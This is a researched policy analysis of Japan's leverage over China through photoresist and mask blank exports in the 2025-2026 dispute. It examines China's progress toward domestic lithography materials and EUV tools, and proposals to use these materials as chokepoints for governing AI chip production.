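On 26 January Takaichi tried to ease the dispute by saying that Japan would not automatically fight if China and the United States clashed over Taiwan, but she didn't withdraw her original remarks. On 24 February China barred dual-use exports to 20 Japanese entities, including units of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, and put another 20 under closer scrutiny.

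China added 40 more Japanese entities to its export control and watch lists on 29 June. Hsiao (2026), in *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*, reports that 20 went on each list. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily describes the rules for each in *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026). No one, including foreign companies that resell Chinese goods, may supply Chinese dual-use items to the 20 entities on the control list, which include military research centres and defence contractors. Exporters to the 20 on the watch list must submit a risk assessment and promise in writing that the goods won't help Japan's military. The commerce ministry has no deadline for its decision.

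None of the entities China Daily names makes EUV resist or mask blanks. Mitsui E&S, which is on the watch list, is an engineering company and not part of Mitsui Chemicals.

The effects spread well beyond the armed forces. Chinese customs data for June show no shipments to Japan of gallium, dysprosium, terbium or yttrium, and Japanese companies increasingly complained of shortages. One month without shipments could reflect slow licensing, but supplies had already been disrupted for months.

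China next acted against dichlorosilane, a chipmaking material that it buys from Japan. From 8 September, importers of the Japanese chemical had to pay Chinese customs a cash deposit of up to 99.2% of a shipment's value, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026). The measure covers Shin-Etsu, Denal Silane and other Japanese exporters, and is provisional until China finishes investigating whether they sold the chemical at unfairly low prices. Kihara protested and said Japan would respond appropriately.

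Dichlorosilane is a gas that chipmakers use to form thin films containing silicon on wafers. It is not a resist or any other EUV input, and makers of logic and memory chips need it whatever type of lithography they use. Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure grade. The deposits therefore raise the price of an important chemical for China's chipmakers while helping Chinese producers of the gas sell to them.

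Relations had improved only slightly by late November. Takaichi and Xi Jinping, China's leader, shook hands at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November but held no separate talks. Five days later China extended its suspension of controls on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026), but the restrictions on Japan stayed in force.

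Ordinary trade continued throughout the dispute. Japan's exports to China in October 2026 were worth 13.3% more than a year earlier, according to *Japan’s exports set record in October on strong chip-related demand* (The Business Times, 2026). The total doesn't show what happened to photoresist exports, but it suggests that trade between the two countries did not break down generally.

### Did Japan ever cut off resist?

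Neither government has confirmed a cutoff of photoresist supplies. Talk of one resumed in July 2026, but the Hindustan Times chronology, which runs to 19 November, lists no Japanese curb on photoresist.

The most specific claim to the contrary appeared in November 2026. *Trung Quốc chỉ tự sản xuất được 3% vật liệu quang khắc*, on the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới, reports that Japan had changed its export control order a year earlier to require case-by-case licences for advanced resists, including ArF and EUV, and that reviews now took 90 days instead of 30. It cites Li Yang of Sinolink Securities, a Shanghai broker, as saying that about 110 Chinese chip companies faced closer checks.

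Much of this is hard to believe. It contradicts Kihara's denial, EUV resist had needed a licence for years, and METI had already given 90 days as its standard review period in 2019. Only the listing of ArF resist would matter. A secret change to the list is close to impossible, because Japan would have had to publish the amendment, as it did with the 23 items in 2023, and exporters would have had to follow it openly.

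Restrictions short of a published ban would be harder to detect. METI could take longer over licences for EUV resist. If it suspects a military use, it can also require an individual exporter to apply for a licence for unlisted goods, and outsiders might never hear of it. Companies can also ration supplies to their customers. The evidence against a published ban is therefore much stronger than the evidence against delays for particular Chinese fabs.

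Trade statistics might not settle the question, since they did not show the five-week halt in EUV resist shipments to South Korea in 2019. A complete halt in ArF resist shipments to China should be easier to see, because China buys far more of it, but a pause in shipments to a few small fabs could easily go unnoticed in the total.

### What each side can withhold

Cutting off photoresist exports would give Japan leverage over China quickly, because resist has a short shelf life. The Commercial Times puts the shelf life of advanced grades at three to six months, while a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times gives six to twelve. By either estimate, Chinese fabs would run short within a year, and probably much sooner, since few buy as much as they could use before it expires. Another Chinese columnist warned that some plants could shut down within a month, but that would happen only if they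 held almost no stock.

An interruption in 2021 gives some idea of the damage. Shin-Etsu reportedly halted deliveries to China because of production problems. Output efficiency at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, then fell by 20%, and the memory maker Yangtze Memory delayed deliveries. These claims come from a pseudonymous columnist in Asia Times, and TrendForce repeats the SMIC figure from the Commercial Times, so they are weak evidence of the size of the loss.

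The direct cost to Japan as a whole would be small. Consultants at Frost & Sullivan put the entire Chinese resist market at 7 billion yuan ($1.05 billion) in 2025. Naoya Sawazu, a Japanese trade expert, gives a figure of 12.3 billion yuan, or about $1.8 billion at the same exchange rate. Even if Japanese companies supplied all of China's resist, their sales would equal only 0.1% to 0.2% of Japan's goods exports at the October 2026 rate of $74.1 billion a month. A few companies would bear nearly all of the loss, and might never win the customers back.

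China's response could cost Japan much more. China controls roughly 90% of the world's supply of rare earths, which Japanese companies need for magnets in cars and electronics. Japan is the second-largest maker of these magnets but depends heavily on Chinese raw materials.

In 2010, during a territorial dispute, China briefly halted rare-earth exports to Japan, which was importing about 28,000 tons a year, some 90% of it from China. Japanese companies then looked for other sources, and Shin-Etsu opened a plant in Vietnam that could recover about 1,000 tons a year from discarded electronics. The World Trade Organization ruled against China's export controls in 2014. Japanese manufacturers had 15 years to prepare for another shortage, but they were worried again in 2026 when dysprosium and terbium ran short.

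Japan has some advantage in stockpiling, because metals and their oxides keep for years and resist does not. A stockpile of dysprosium can supply a magnet maker throughout a long dispute, while a Chinese fab can't store enough ArF resist to last more than a year. But by mid-2026 Japan had already gone months with little or no new supply of some minerals, so it would enter another round of the dispute with smaller reserves.

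Shin-Etsu makes resist, which Japan could withhold from China, but it also sells dichlorosilane in China and needs rare earths for its other businesses. If Japan banned resist exports, China could retaliate against the same company by restricting its dichlorosilane sales or its supply of rare earths.

China's market gives it another advantage, because it can restrict Japanese goods that its own companies can replace and keep buying those they cannot. It targeted dichlorosilane, which it accuses Japan of selling too cheaply, rather than photoresist, where Chinese producers are much weaker. Japan has less room to choose this way, because the resists whose loss would hurt China most also earn Japanese companies money there.

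Japan did not ban photoresist exports when China stopped shipping several minerals, which suggests that it considered a ban too damaging at that point. It is unclear whether Japan feared retaliation or saw no need to use its strongest measure. Japan might decide differently in a military crisis over Taiwan, when protecting trade would matter less.

### Why the pressure would come through DUV

A ban on EUV resist, blanks and pellicles would hardly affect China's current chip output. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV scanner to China, so Chinese fabs have no production line that uses these materials. A ban could slow laboratories working on a Chinese EUV process, but they need only small samples, which are easier to obtain through intermediaries than production quantities.

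China uses a great deal of DUV resist but makes very little. Chinese producers met about 3% of domestic demand for KrF resist in 2025 and less than 1% for ArF, according to an industry association cited by Báo Mới. Fabs use ArF for chips from 65 nm down to 7 nm, and KrF for many older chips and for the coarser layers of advanced ones. Most advanced chips therefore need both, and a fab can't finish a wafer if it lacks the resist for even one layer.

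Making advanced chips without EUV also uses more resist, because it takes extra exposures and each one usually needs a fresh coat. AI processors and other chips that China has the most trouble replacing with imports would therefore be among the first affected by a shortage of ArF resist.

A resist ban would also affect the scanners that China already owns, which the 2023 controls can't touch.

A general ban would be crude, however, because it would hit makers of car and household chips as well as makers of AI processors. It would also hit the fabs that TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix run in China unless Japan exempted them. Individual licences would let METI supply some customers and refuse others. But ArF resist works the same way for many kinds of chip, so METI would have to trust a fab's account of where it used each bottle.

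Japan also has less of a monopoly in DUV resist than in EUV resist. The American company DuPont and the South Korean company Dongjin Semichem are both established suppliers. Neither could quickly replace all Japanese supplies to China, but Japan would need American and South Korean cooperation to make a long ban effective.

To control positive ArF resist, METI would only have to change "below 193 nm" in entry 19 to "193 nm or below". Controlling KrF resist would require a higher wavelength limit. In 2023, nearly three months passed between CISTEC's comments on the draft rules and their taking effect. If METI followed the same procedure, Chinese fabs could use that time to stockpile resist. Because resist has a shelf life of three to six months, they could prepare for a short ban but not a long one.

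## China's efforts to replace Japanese resists and mask blanks

Chinese companies have a strong reason to develop EUV materials, but without access to ASML's EUV scanners they have no production machine to test them on. By late 2026, none was known to sell an EUV resist or mask blank in volume. Their record with DUV materials is a better guide to how fast they can catch up. Chinese fabs own many DUV scanners but still buy almost all their advanced resist abroad.

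### How much resist China makes

G-line and i-line resists, the oldest in wide use, work with light of 436 and 365 nm respectively. Chinese companies supply more than a fifth of the country's demand for them, mainly for power chips and LEDs, according to TrendForce's *China Pushes Advanced Photoresist as Xuzhou B&C Targets KrF and ArF* (2026). That article and Tom's Hardware's *China developing critical chipmaking supply chains* both report that Chinese companies are much weaker in the DUV resists, KrF and ArF.

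| Resist | Share of Chinese demand met at home | Date | Source | Furthest stage reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G-line and i-line | More than 20% | March 2026 | TrendForce | Volume supply |
| KrF | Less than 5% | About 2024 | Tom's Hardware | Volume supply, but small |
| KrF | About 3% | 2025 | An industry association, in Báo Mới | As above |
| ArF | Less than 1% | About 2024 | Tom's Hardware | Qualified products, first sales |
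| EUV | None reported | March 2026 | TrendForce | Research and development |

Company sales suggest that these estimates are probably somewhat low or out of date. Chinese fabs spend about a sixth of their resist budget on g-line and i-line, a third on KrF and half on ArF. If Chinese makers supply 20% of the g-line and i-line resist, 5% of the KrF and 1% of the ArF, they have about 5% of the market by value. But Red Avenue New Materials, which owns the resist maker Beijing Kehua, sold nearly 200 million yuan of semiconductor resist in the first half of 2025, according to TrendForce. At that rate, it alone would hold about 6% of a 7 billion yuan market. The true total for Chinese makers may be nearer 10%.

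TrendForce also cites a figure of less than 1% for China's share of KrF and ArF resist, which could be a share of the world market. China buys about 30% of the world's wafer resist, so 3% of Chinese demand is about 1% of global demand.

A pseudonymous columnist quoted by Asia Times says China aims to supply 40% of its own resist in 2026. TrendForce cites an estimate of around 10% for 2024. China looks unlikely to reach the target for wafer resist. Even if Chinese companies made all the g-line and i-line resist the country uses, they would still need nearly 30% of the KrF and ArF market to reach 40%. The target may include cheaper resists for displays and circuit boards.

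### Passing a test and selling by the tonne

Xuzhou B&C Chemical makes resists and most of their ingredients, including the polymers and photoacid generators. It has been building this supply chain since 2006 and has supplied JSR since 2012. Hubble, an investment company linked to Huawei, invested 300 million yuan in B&C in 2021. In March 2026, B&C's chairman, Fu Zhiwei, said that its better KrF and ArF resists had passed verification at leading foundries and that sales were starting to grow, though the company has an obvious interest in sounding confident. According to TrendForce, he wants to mass-produce several core resists for advanced chips within five years, which would be about 25 years after B&C began building the supply chain.

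Qualification has so far brought its competitors little revenue from ArF resist. Jiangsu Nata Opto-electronic Material, one of the first Chinese companies to develop an ArF resist, earned just over 10 million yuan ($1.44 million) from it in 2024, according to China Daily's *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self sufficiency*. That is about 0.3% of what China spends on ArF resist in a year. Nata says it can make 50 tonnes annually. In 2018, South Korea paid an average of very roughly $140 to $180 a kilogram for Japanese resist, and at those prices Nata's revenue would correspond to eight to ten tonnes. ArF resist costs more than the average, so Nata probably sold less than that and used only a small part of its capacity, if the plant could already make 50 tonnes a year in 2024.

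Hengkun New Materials has had more success with simpler products. Its sales of spin-on carbon, a film that lies under the resist and helps with etching, tripled in three years to 232 million yuan in 2024, more than 10% of the Chinese market. TrendForce reports that its KrF resist brought in only 13.5 million yuan that year, although sales had grown almost thirtyfold since 2022. Fabs may have accepted the carbon film sooner because it doesn't have to record an image.

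The newest plant belongs to Dinglong, a chemical company in Wuhan. It can make 300 tonnes of KrF and ArF resist a year (Tang, 2026, *Dinglong Starts Mass Production at China’s First Full-Process IC Photoresist Plant*). At 2 ml per wafer, that would coat about 150 million layers. If each wafer needed 30 such layers, the plant could supply fabs that process about 400,000 wafers a month. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, runs three fabs with a capacity of around 100,000 wafers a month each (Tom's Hardware, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*). Real fabs may use several times as much resist per wafer, but on these numbers China could build enough capacity fairly quickly. Getting fabs to approve each resist for each layer is harder.

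### From an EUV paper to a production resist

China issued its first test standard for EUV resist in October 2025, according to TrendForce. A common standard lets laboratories compare their measurements of dose, line width and roughness. In March 2026, TrendForce still described Chinese EUV resists as being in research and development, whereas Nata already sells its ArF resist.

As a necessary first step, a research paper typically shows that a new resist can print a fine line at a certain dose, often over a tiny area. An electron microscope image covering one square micrometre of contact holes spaced 40 nm apart shows about 625 holes. To establish a failure rate below 3 in 100 billion, a researcher would need to see 100 billion holes without a flaw. That would require 160 million such images, which would take about 50 years at ten seconds each.

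Production also requires far more resist than laboratory work. A chemist can make a few millilitres in a flask and use the best batch for the paper, while a fab that processes 100,000 wafers a month uses about 200 litres a month for one layer, and every bottle has to perform like the one the fab approved. The supplier needs tonnes of pure ingredients, and its resist must also pass the customer's qualification tests. A supplier can meet these requirements with the same molecule as in the paper, but doing so takes years of work with a customer, and no Chinese fab yet has an EUV production line on which to do it.

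### Checking the figures for mask blanks

China is further behind in mask blanks. Jia Songtao, product director of the blank maker Zhongke Zhuoer, told the Hong Kong news site HK01 for its article *晶片產業之戰* that the country needs about 120,000 blanks a month and has the capacity to make 2,000 to 3,000. These figures imply that China could make about 2% of the blanks it needs.

The demand figure, which comes to 1.44 million blanks a year, looks high. Ten mask makers around the world reported in a survey that they delivered only 558,834 masks in the year to June 2020. Demand has grown since then, mask shops reject some blanks, and the survey didn't cover every company. Jia may also have counted blanks for products other than chips. But for the figure to be right, China alone would have to use more than two and a half times as many blanks as those ten companies delivered masks. Jia also has an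 interest in a high figure, because a wide gap between supply and demand helps a Chinese blank maker attract investors and customers.

Even if this estimate of demand is far too high and China needs only 40,000 blanks a month, Chinese makers could still supply no more than 5% to 7.5% of them. The capacity figure may also overstate their usable output, because it doesn't show how many plates meet the specification.

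China gets most of its mask blanks for older DUV lithography, including almost all its ArF blanks, from the Japanese companies Hoya and Shin-Etsu. It gets no EUV blanks, which HK01 describes as under embargo. Ordinary ArF blanks are not on Japan's control list, but an unnamed consultant to a Japanese materials company said the company's headquarters had become more cautious about allocating them to China and now asked some customers for more details of the end use. This is one person's account, though it is consistent with informal delays that outsiders would find hard to detect.

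The main obstacle to a Chinese EUV blank is defects rather than volume, since even 2,000 blanks a month is more than four times the number of EUV blanks Samsung uses. A Chinese blank executive told HK01 that the best domestic chromium blanks had three to five times as many defects as Japanese ones, and ArF blanks about ten times as many. HK01 reports that Hoya's newest EUV blanks have less than 0.05 defects per square centimetre, which would leave up to seven in the pattern area. Ten times that density would leave about 70, far too many to hide under the absorber.

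### Why mask shops grew faster

China had four or five independent mask shops around 2020 and has more than fifteen now. HK01 lists several new plants that cost billions of yuan, including a line at Guanshi Technology for masks down to 28 nm and one at the chipmaker SMIC. A manager at one fab's mask division said that the best Chinese shops matched their foreign competitors at 90 nm and above. Progress is slower at smaller nodes. Longtu, one of the older independent shops, was shipping 90 nm masks while customers tested its samples at 65 nm.

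A mask shop buys a finished blank and writes a pattern on it. With enough money, it can also buy most of its machines, hire people who can run them, and start with coarse masks that tolerate small errors. But a blank maker has to produce the flawless surface itself. HK01's interviewees said that polishing recipes don't appear in the published literature and that a company may have to work through thousands of plates to find its own. Chinese makers also lack quartz glass of the required purity and struggle to produce consistent results. Of ten plates from one company, two or three might be excellent while the rest fall outside specification.

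Customers make it harder for Chinese blank makers to improve. A mask shop that receives one bad blank may refuse to try that supplier again for months, and its engineers compare every new product with Hoya's. Even if a Chinese blank is better than Hoya's in some respects, the shop has to adjust its process to the differences. Japanese blanks helped China's mask industry grow but gave it little reason to test Chinese ones. If Japan stopped selling DUV blanks to China, most of the country's new mask shops would have no blanks to make masks from once their stocks ran out.

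Polishing the plates looks more promising. Zhongke Zhuoer says it does this for Hoya, Shin-Etsu and S&S Tech, the Korean company trying to sell EUV blanks to Samsung. Jia claims that some of its results are better than Hoya's. HK01 doesn't report any confirmation from the customers, and a well-polished plate still needs a nearly perfect coating.

### The EUV prototype

Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had completed a prototype EUV scanner early that year. The machine produced EUV light but had made no working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic, according to TrendForce. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) reports that former ASML engineers worked on the machine under false names and used parts from older ASML systems. The mirrors are among the biggest difficulties because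 only Zeiss can make them well enough, according to *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’*, TechRepublic's summary of the Reuters report.

The machine had apparently made no chips by August 2026, when *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) described it as "an EUV prototype with no chips". In late September Richard Yu, a Huawei executive, told reporters that China was developing EUV equipment but still relied on DUV for its advanced chips. He gave no timetable, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

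In October a start-up called Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source without switching it on. The company says the source produces more than 15 watts and has run continuously for over 100 hours, and it expects to need another three to five years to commercialise it. Tom's Hardware, in *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, suspects that Langdao measured the power at the plasma that emits the light, while ASML measures it after the collector mirror. The specifications fit this, since a 1,000 W laser with 2% conversion efficiency gives 20 W at the plasma. If a collector caught half of 15 W and reflected 70% of what it caught, about 5 W would remain.

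Commercial EUV scanners had sources of around 250 W by 2019. An exposure that takes such a scanner 20 seconds would take about 17 minutes with a 5 W source. That is too slow for a fab but fast enough for testing resists, which may be the main use of Langdao's source in the next few years.

In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) reports that experts in South Korea doubt that China can build a commercially viable EUV scanner within ten years. Jinho Ahn of Hanyang University suspects that Beijing publicises prototypes partly to persuade other governments that their export controls are pointless. He said that China had announced an ArF scanner years ago but that he had yet to hear of one in mass production.

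His comparison may be a little harsh. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment says that several of its dry DUV scanners have worked for long periods on production lines and processed more than 10 million wafers in total, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* in the state newspaper Global Times. China also began producing the more advanced immersion type in 2026, according to Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. But James puts China's lithography output at only five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. The leading Chinese DUV machine also uses lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to a Financial Times report cited by Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*.

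ASML shipped its first preproduction EUV system in 2010, and TSMC began volume production with EUV in 2019. If China's prototype was at a similar stage in 2025 and development takes as long, China would reach volume production around 2034. China has the advantage of knowing that the design works, but ASML could buy mirrors from Zeiss and get help from the world's best fabs.

### The circular problem

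A Chinese resist maker needs a working scanner to fully qualify an EUV resist, but engineers need a resist and masks they trust to tune the scanner. If the first lines come out rough, engineers can't tell from the exposure whether the cause is an unstable light source, a distorted mirror, a defective blank or the resist itself, because all four are unproven.

Each group can do a good deal on its own. Resist makers can screen recipes with electron beams, as suppliers elsewhere do. They can also use a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces EUV light without a scanner's source. If two beams from it cross on the wafer, each at an angle θ from the perpendicular, they form bright and dark stripes with a spacing of

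p = λ / (2 sin θ)

At 13.5 nm and an angle of 20 degrees, the stripes are about 20 nm apart, as fine as the lines on a leading-edge chip. The method needs no scanner mirrors or conventional mask. It shows whether the resist can resolve the pattern, but it prints only simple stripes on small areas and can't measure how often a contact hole fails.

Blank makers can also use synchrotron light. According to HK01, a Shanghai company showed at a 2024 conference that it could image EUV mask defects this way, using quartz plates from a Chinese blank maker. A synchrotron is far too large and slow to inspect every blank in production, so the company still has to develop a factory machine based on the method.

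China can also use foreign resist and mask blanks to develop its prototype scanner before domestic materials are ready. The prototype's builders already buy parts second-hand through middlemen, and a few litres of Japanese resist or a handful of blanks would be easier to hide than scanner parts. If engineers knew that the resist and blanks worked elsewhere, they could attribute remaining faults to their machine. Once they had tuned it, Chinese resist and blank makers could use it to test their own products. Old resist would be less useful because it expires, but a used mask can last for years.

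A team that learns to coat scanner mirrors with molybdenum and silicon learns much of what it needs to make mask blanks. But a small particle on a scanner mirror reduces the light only slightly, because the mirror is far out of focus, while the same particle in a blank is printed on every chip made with that mask. Chinese mirror makers could therefore succeed well before Chinese blank makers do.

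This circular dependency seems to delay China rather than stop it, but the delay could be long. Dongjin, the South Korean company, needed more than two years to qualify one EUV resist at a Samsung fab with working scanners and Japanese blanks. If the Chinese prototype makes its first chips in 2030 and qualification begins then, a Chinese resist would be ready in about 2032 at the earliest. Some of the work can start sooner, but the final tests require a stable machine. HK01's account of how the leading blank makers reduced their defects also suggests a long delay. Each halving took hundreds of trial runs, while the makers of inspection and coating machines improved their equipment alongside them.

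### Do restrictions speed up substitution?

Many people in the industry think that restricting supplies to China speeds up its development of domestic alternatives. China Daily credits US-led controls with driving Chinese suppliers forward, and Naoya Sawazu, a Japanese trade expert, expects that any interruption in resist supplies would hasten China's move to domestic materials, according to 自由財經. ASML's finance chief has made a similar argument against the MATCH Act, a proposed US law, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. The bill would hurt ASML's business in China, so he has a commercial reason to make this argument.

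There is some evidence that export restrictions speed up China's replacement of foreign suppliers. Gao reports in *China lifts semiconductor equipment localization to 35%* that Chinese tools made up 35% of the chipmaking equipment used in China in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier and above the government's target of 30%. The United States and its allies had been restricting such equipment since 2022. Chinese fabs could still buy DUV resist freely, and Chinese resist makers gained much less market share.

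Restrictions may make Chinese fabs more willing to try domestic resists. A fab that can buy ArF resist from JSR has no reason to risk its yield on a new supplier, even if the government urges it to. If JSR's deliveries stopped, the fab would give Chinese suppliers all the scanner time and data they wanted. That would remove much of the delay in qualifying their resists, but the suppliers would still have to learn how to make purer polymers.

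Lithography tools are the main evidence against the argument that export controls speed up China's replacement of foreign suppliers. They face the strictest controls, and China has made the least progress in them. If pressure alone decided the pace, China would be doing better in scanners than in equipment that is easier to make. Observers quoted by Global Times say that China will keep replacing foreign suppliers whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. If they are right, an embargo adds less to China's determination than critics of the embargo fear.

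Even a large acceleration would come too late to help fabs through a resist ban. If Chinese sales grow by a fraction g each year and demand grows by m, the number of years needed to raise the Chinese share from s₀ to s₁ is

t = ln(s₁ / s₀) / ln((1 + g) / (1 + m))

Red Avenue's resist sales have recently grown by more than 50% a year, and forecasters expect Chinese demand for KrF and ArF to grow by about 12%. If all Chinese makers grew by 50%, they would take about eight years to go from 5% to half of the KrF market, and 13 years to go from 1% to half of the ArF market. Suppose a ban made their sales double every year instead. They would need four years for KrF and almost seven for ArF, while the resist already in Chinese fabs would expire within months. (A ban would also shrink the market by closing fabs, which would raise the Chinese share without adding any resist.)

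The acceleration would affect Japanese suppliers later, when they tried to win back their customers. The formula yields no result for EUV resist because China's share is starting from zero.

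## Proposals to use these materials to control advanced chip production

A government that wants to control who makes AI chips can restrict the chips themselves, the machines that make them, or the materials those machines use up. Most proposals concentrate on chips and machines. Resist and mask blanks appear in few of them, usually in a list or a footnote. Resist has one advantage over machines as a means of control. A fab that already owns its scanners still needs more resist every month.

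### Who has proposed what

Much of the early work came from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) assesses how competitive different countries were in making chips. Khan's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021), a policy brief from the same month, treats China's dependence on foreign chips as a source of security benefits. CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints* suggests tax credits for companies that make chipmaking equipment.

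In *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, Lin uses CSET's market data from about 2021 to examine inputs that are less well known than the scanner. Japan then had 53% of the market for advanced masks and 96% of the market for the tracks that coat and develop resist. Two Japanese companies made 91% of electron-beam writing tools, which are also used to draw patterns on masks. Lin gives no shares for resist or blanks, but points out that a large share matters less if other countries could easily make the product. For example, Japan supplies 88% of wafer-handling machines, but the technology is fairly simple and five other countries also have it. By that test, EUV resist and blanks are much stronger chokepoints.

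*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that governments can regulate AI through computing power more easily than through data or algorithms. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, their owners can keep others from using them, regulators can count them, and very few companies can make the chips. The paper cites TSMC, ASML and NVIDIA, among others, as evidence of this concentration. It mentions chipmaking materials in a footnote about catching fabs that under-report their output.

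Several proposals from 2026 also rely on controlling chips and equipment. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the concentrated supply chain as a "governance asset" and would preserve it with export controls on manufacturing equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would track every new AI chip from the fab to a controlled facility. It considers a halt in production feasible because there are only a handful of fabs, packaging plants, EUV suppliers and makers of the memory used in AI processors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares controls on advanced lithography to those on uranium enrichment, but says the comparison is imperfect.

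The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose researchers fear that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, has drafted a treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the size of AI training runs. Their outline includes export controls on "chip manufacturing inputs", which could cover photoresist, but the explanation that follows mentions only chips and equipment. In an earlier MIRI paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) would explicitly restrict both equipment and materials, and give silicon wafers as their example of a material. They think implementing this would take significant effort.

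*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) contains the clearest proposal to include lithography materials in controls on chip production. Joep Meindertsma of the campaign group PauseAI is a co-author. The paper proposes that an international body keep a register of goods needed to make frontier chips, including EUV masks, blanks and pellicles, "specialty photoresists", scanners, optics, process gases and packaging machines. Suppliers would declare their transfers, attach barcodes or radio tags to physical parts, and admit inspectors. The paper's only examples of inspection toolmakers are the American companies KLA and Applied Materials, though Lasertec of Japan leads in finding buried defects in EUV blanks.

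These proposals would control chip production to deny chips to a rival, to limit how many the world makes, or to check what fabs are making. Materials suit some of these purposes much better than others.

### Denying materials to a rival

A supplier's government can deny materials to a rival by refusing export licences, after which the rival's fabs use up their stocks. Equipment controls work more slowly because scanners already delivered keep working. American lawmakers have complained about this. According to IBS Electronics, an electronics vendor, a bipartisan group led by John Moolenaar and Brian Mast asked the US government to seek countrywide limits on tools, their subcomponents and servicing. Withholding parts and servicing would also affect machines already delivered. Withholding resist would affect them within months, but the lawmakers' request, as IBS Electronics describes it, does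 not cover materials.

Japan could do most of this alone for EUV resist, but for DUV resist it would need the United States and South Korea to restrict their own companies.

### Illustration 1: how long a resist cutoff takes to bite

Suppose a fab has enough EUV resist for four months of normal production, its newest bottles expire in eight months, and a replacement will take two years. These are illustrative figures, and real stocks vary. If the fab runs at a fraction f of its normal output, its resist lasts

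T = min(S / f, L)

months, where S is the stock in months of normal use and L is the time until the newest bottles expire.

| Output during the cutoff | Resist lasts | Production lost over two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 4 months | 20 months' worth |
| 50% | 8 months | 20 months' worth |
| 25% | 8 months, with half the stock expiring unused | 22 months' worth |

Running at half speed postpones the shutdown without reducing the total loss, but it lets the fab choose what to make. If AI processors normally take a quarter of its EUV wafers, the fab can make them at the full rate for eight months by cutting everything else by two thirds. The cutoff would then affect phone makers almost immediately but AI developers much later.

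Normal production could stop sooner than this if a fab has less of one resist than of the others, because running out of the resist for a single layer is enough to stop it. However, chips would keep coming out for some weeks after the last EUV exposure, as wafers went through the remaining steps. Once the replacement arrived, new wafers would take about three months to become chips.

The result depends mostly on how long it takes to replace the resist. If another supplier's resist needed only six more months of testing, the fab could make its stock last by running at two thirds of normal output, and would not have to close.

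Even a complete shutdown would leave AI developers with the chips they already own. A cutoff therefore only stops a country's computing power from growing, and only after a delay. This makes it a poor response to a dangerous AI system that already exists or that a developer could train on existing chips.

### The cost of denial

Defense One (2024) describes EUV photoresist as a chokepoint and notes that even South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers depend on Japan for it. China, the most likely target of a cutoff, has no EUV production line, so a cutoff would instead stop EUV production at these chipmakers and Intel.

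A cutoff aimed at China would have to cover DUV resist, so it would also affect the production of ordinary chips. Some Americans might welcome that. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, questions whether the United States should let China gain a foothold even in older chips, because a country that dominated them could paralyse other economies. It cites China's rare-earth controls as an example of this kind of pressure. Japan would have to expect such pressure in response to a ban.

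Denying supplies also gives the target a reason to find other suppliers. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that broad American controls have "turbocharged" China's efforts to do without American tools, and that toolmakers in both China and third countries have gained. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* counters that China wanted to end its dependence on foreign tools long before the controls. According to *China Faces 'Critical Chokepoint' in Advanced Chipmaking Tools, Think Tank Says* (Fang, 2025), a July 2025 CSET study found that China had made little progress in lithography over five years of trying.

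Both arguments can be right, but a ban also determines which foreign suppliers lose sales in the meantime. If Japan alone withheld DUV resist, DuPont and Dongjin would be the obvious companies to gain sales.

### Limiting total output by agreement

Governments that wanted to slow AI down everywhere could agree to limit how many advanced chips the world makes. Sastry and colleagues discuss an annual "compute quota" of this kind, but say it would raise prices, face opposition from powerful chipmakers and reduce investment in new fabs. It also wouldn't let governments choose who gets the chips. As an alternative, they suggest that governments buy most or all leading AI chips at market prices and release them gradually. Chipmakers would keep their incentive to invest, but whoever ran the scheme would have a lot of power.

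Al Ramiah and colleagues propose giving each producing country a quota and requiring its chipmakers to apply for production licences. They compare this to how the US Drug Enforcement Administration limits the manufacture of controlled drugs. A chipmaker that exceeded its quota could lose access to lithography tools and other inputs.

Resist could help enforce such a quota, since a fab that lost its supply would have to stop within months. Limiting the supply of resist would be much less useful, because a fab can switch resist from one product to another. If AI chips took a quarter of all EUV wafers and governments halved the supply of resist, chipmakers could still double their output of AI chips by making nothing else. To slow AI, governments would have to limit AI chips directly.

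The moratorium that Barnett and colleagues describe is simpler. All production of new AI chips would stop, and rival states could confirm with satellite images and electricity readings that the fabs had shut down. Inspectors can tell whether a fab is running more easily than whether it makes 50,000 wafers or 60,000. Barnett and colleagues think a state might even impose the moratorium unilaterally as a last resort. If resist makers also stopped deliveries, any remaining resist would soon expire. A country that wanted to restart in secret would first have to obtain fresh resist, which would give other governments more time to notice.

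Fabs could stop making AI chips and continue making phone chips only if inspectors could tell the two apart. A ban on EUV photoresists would halt both, along with all other leading-edge chip production.

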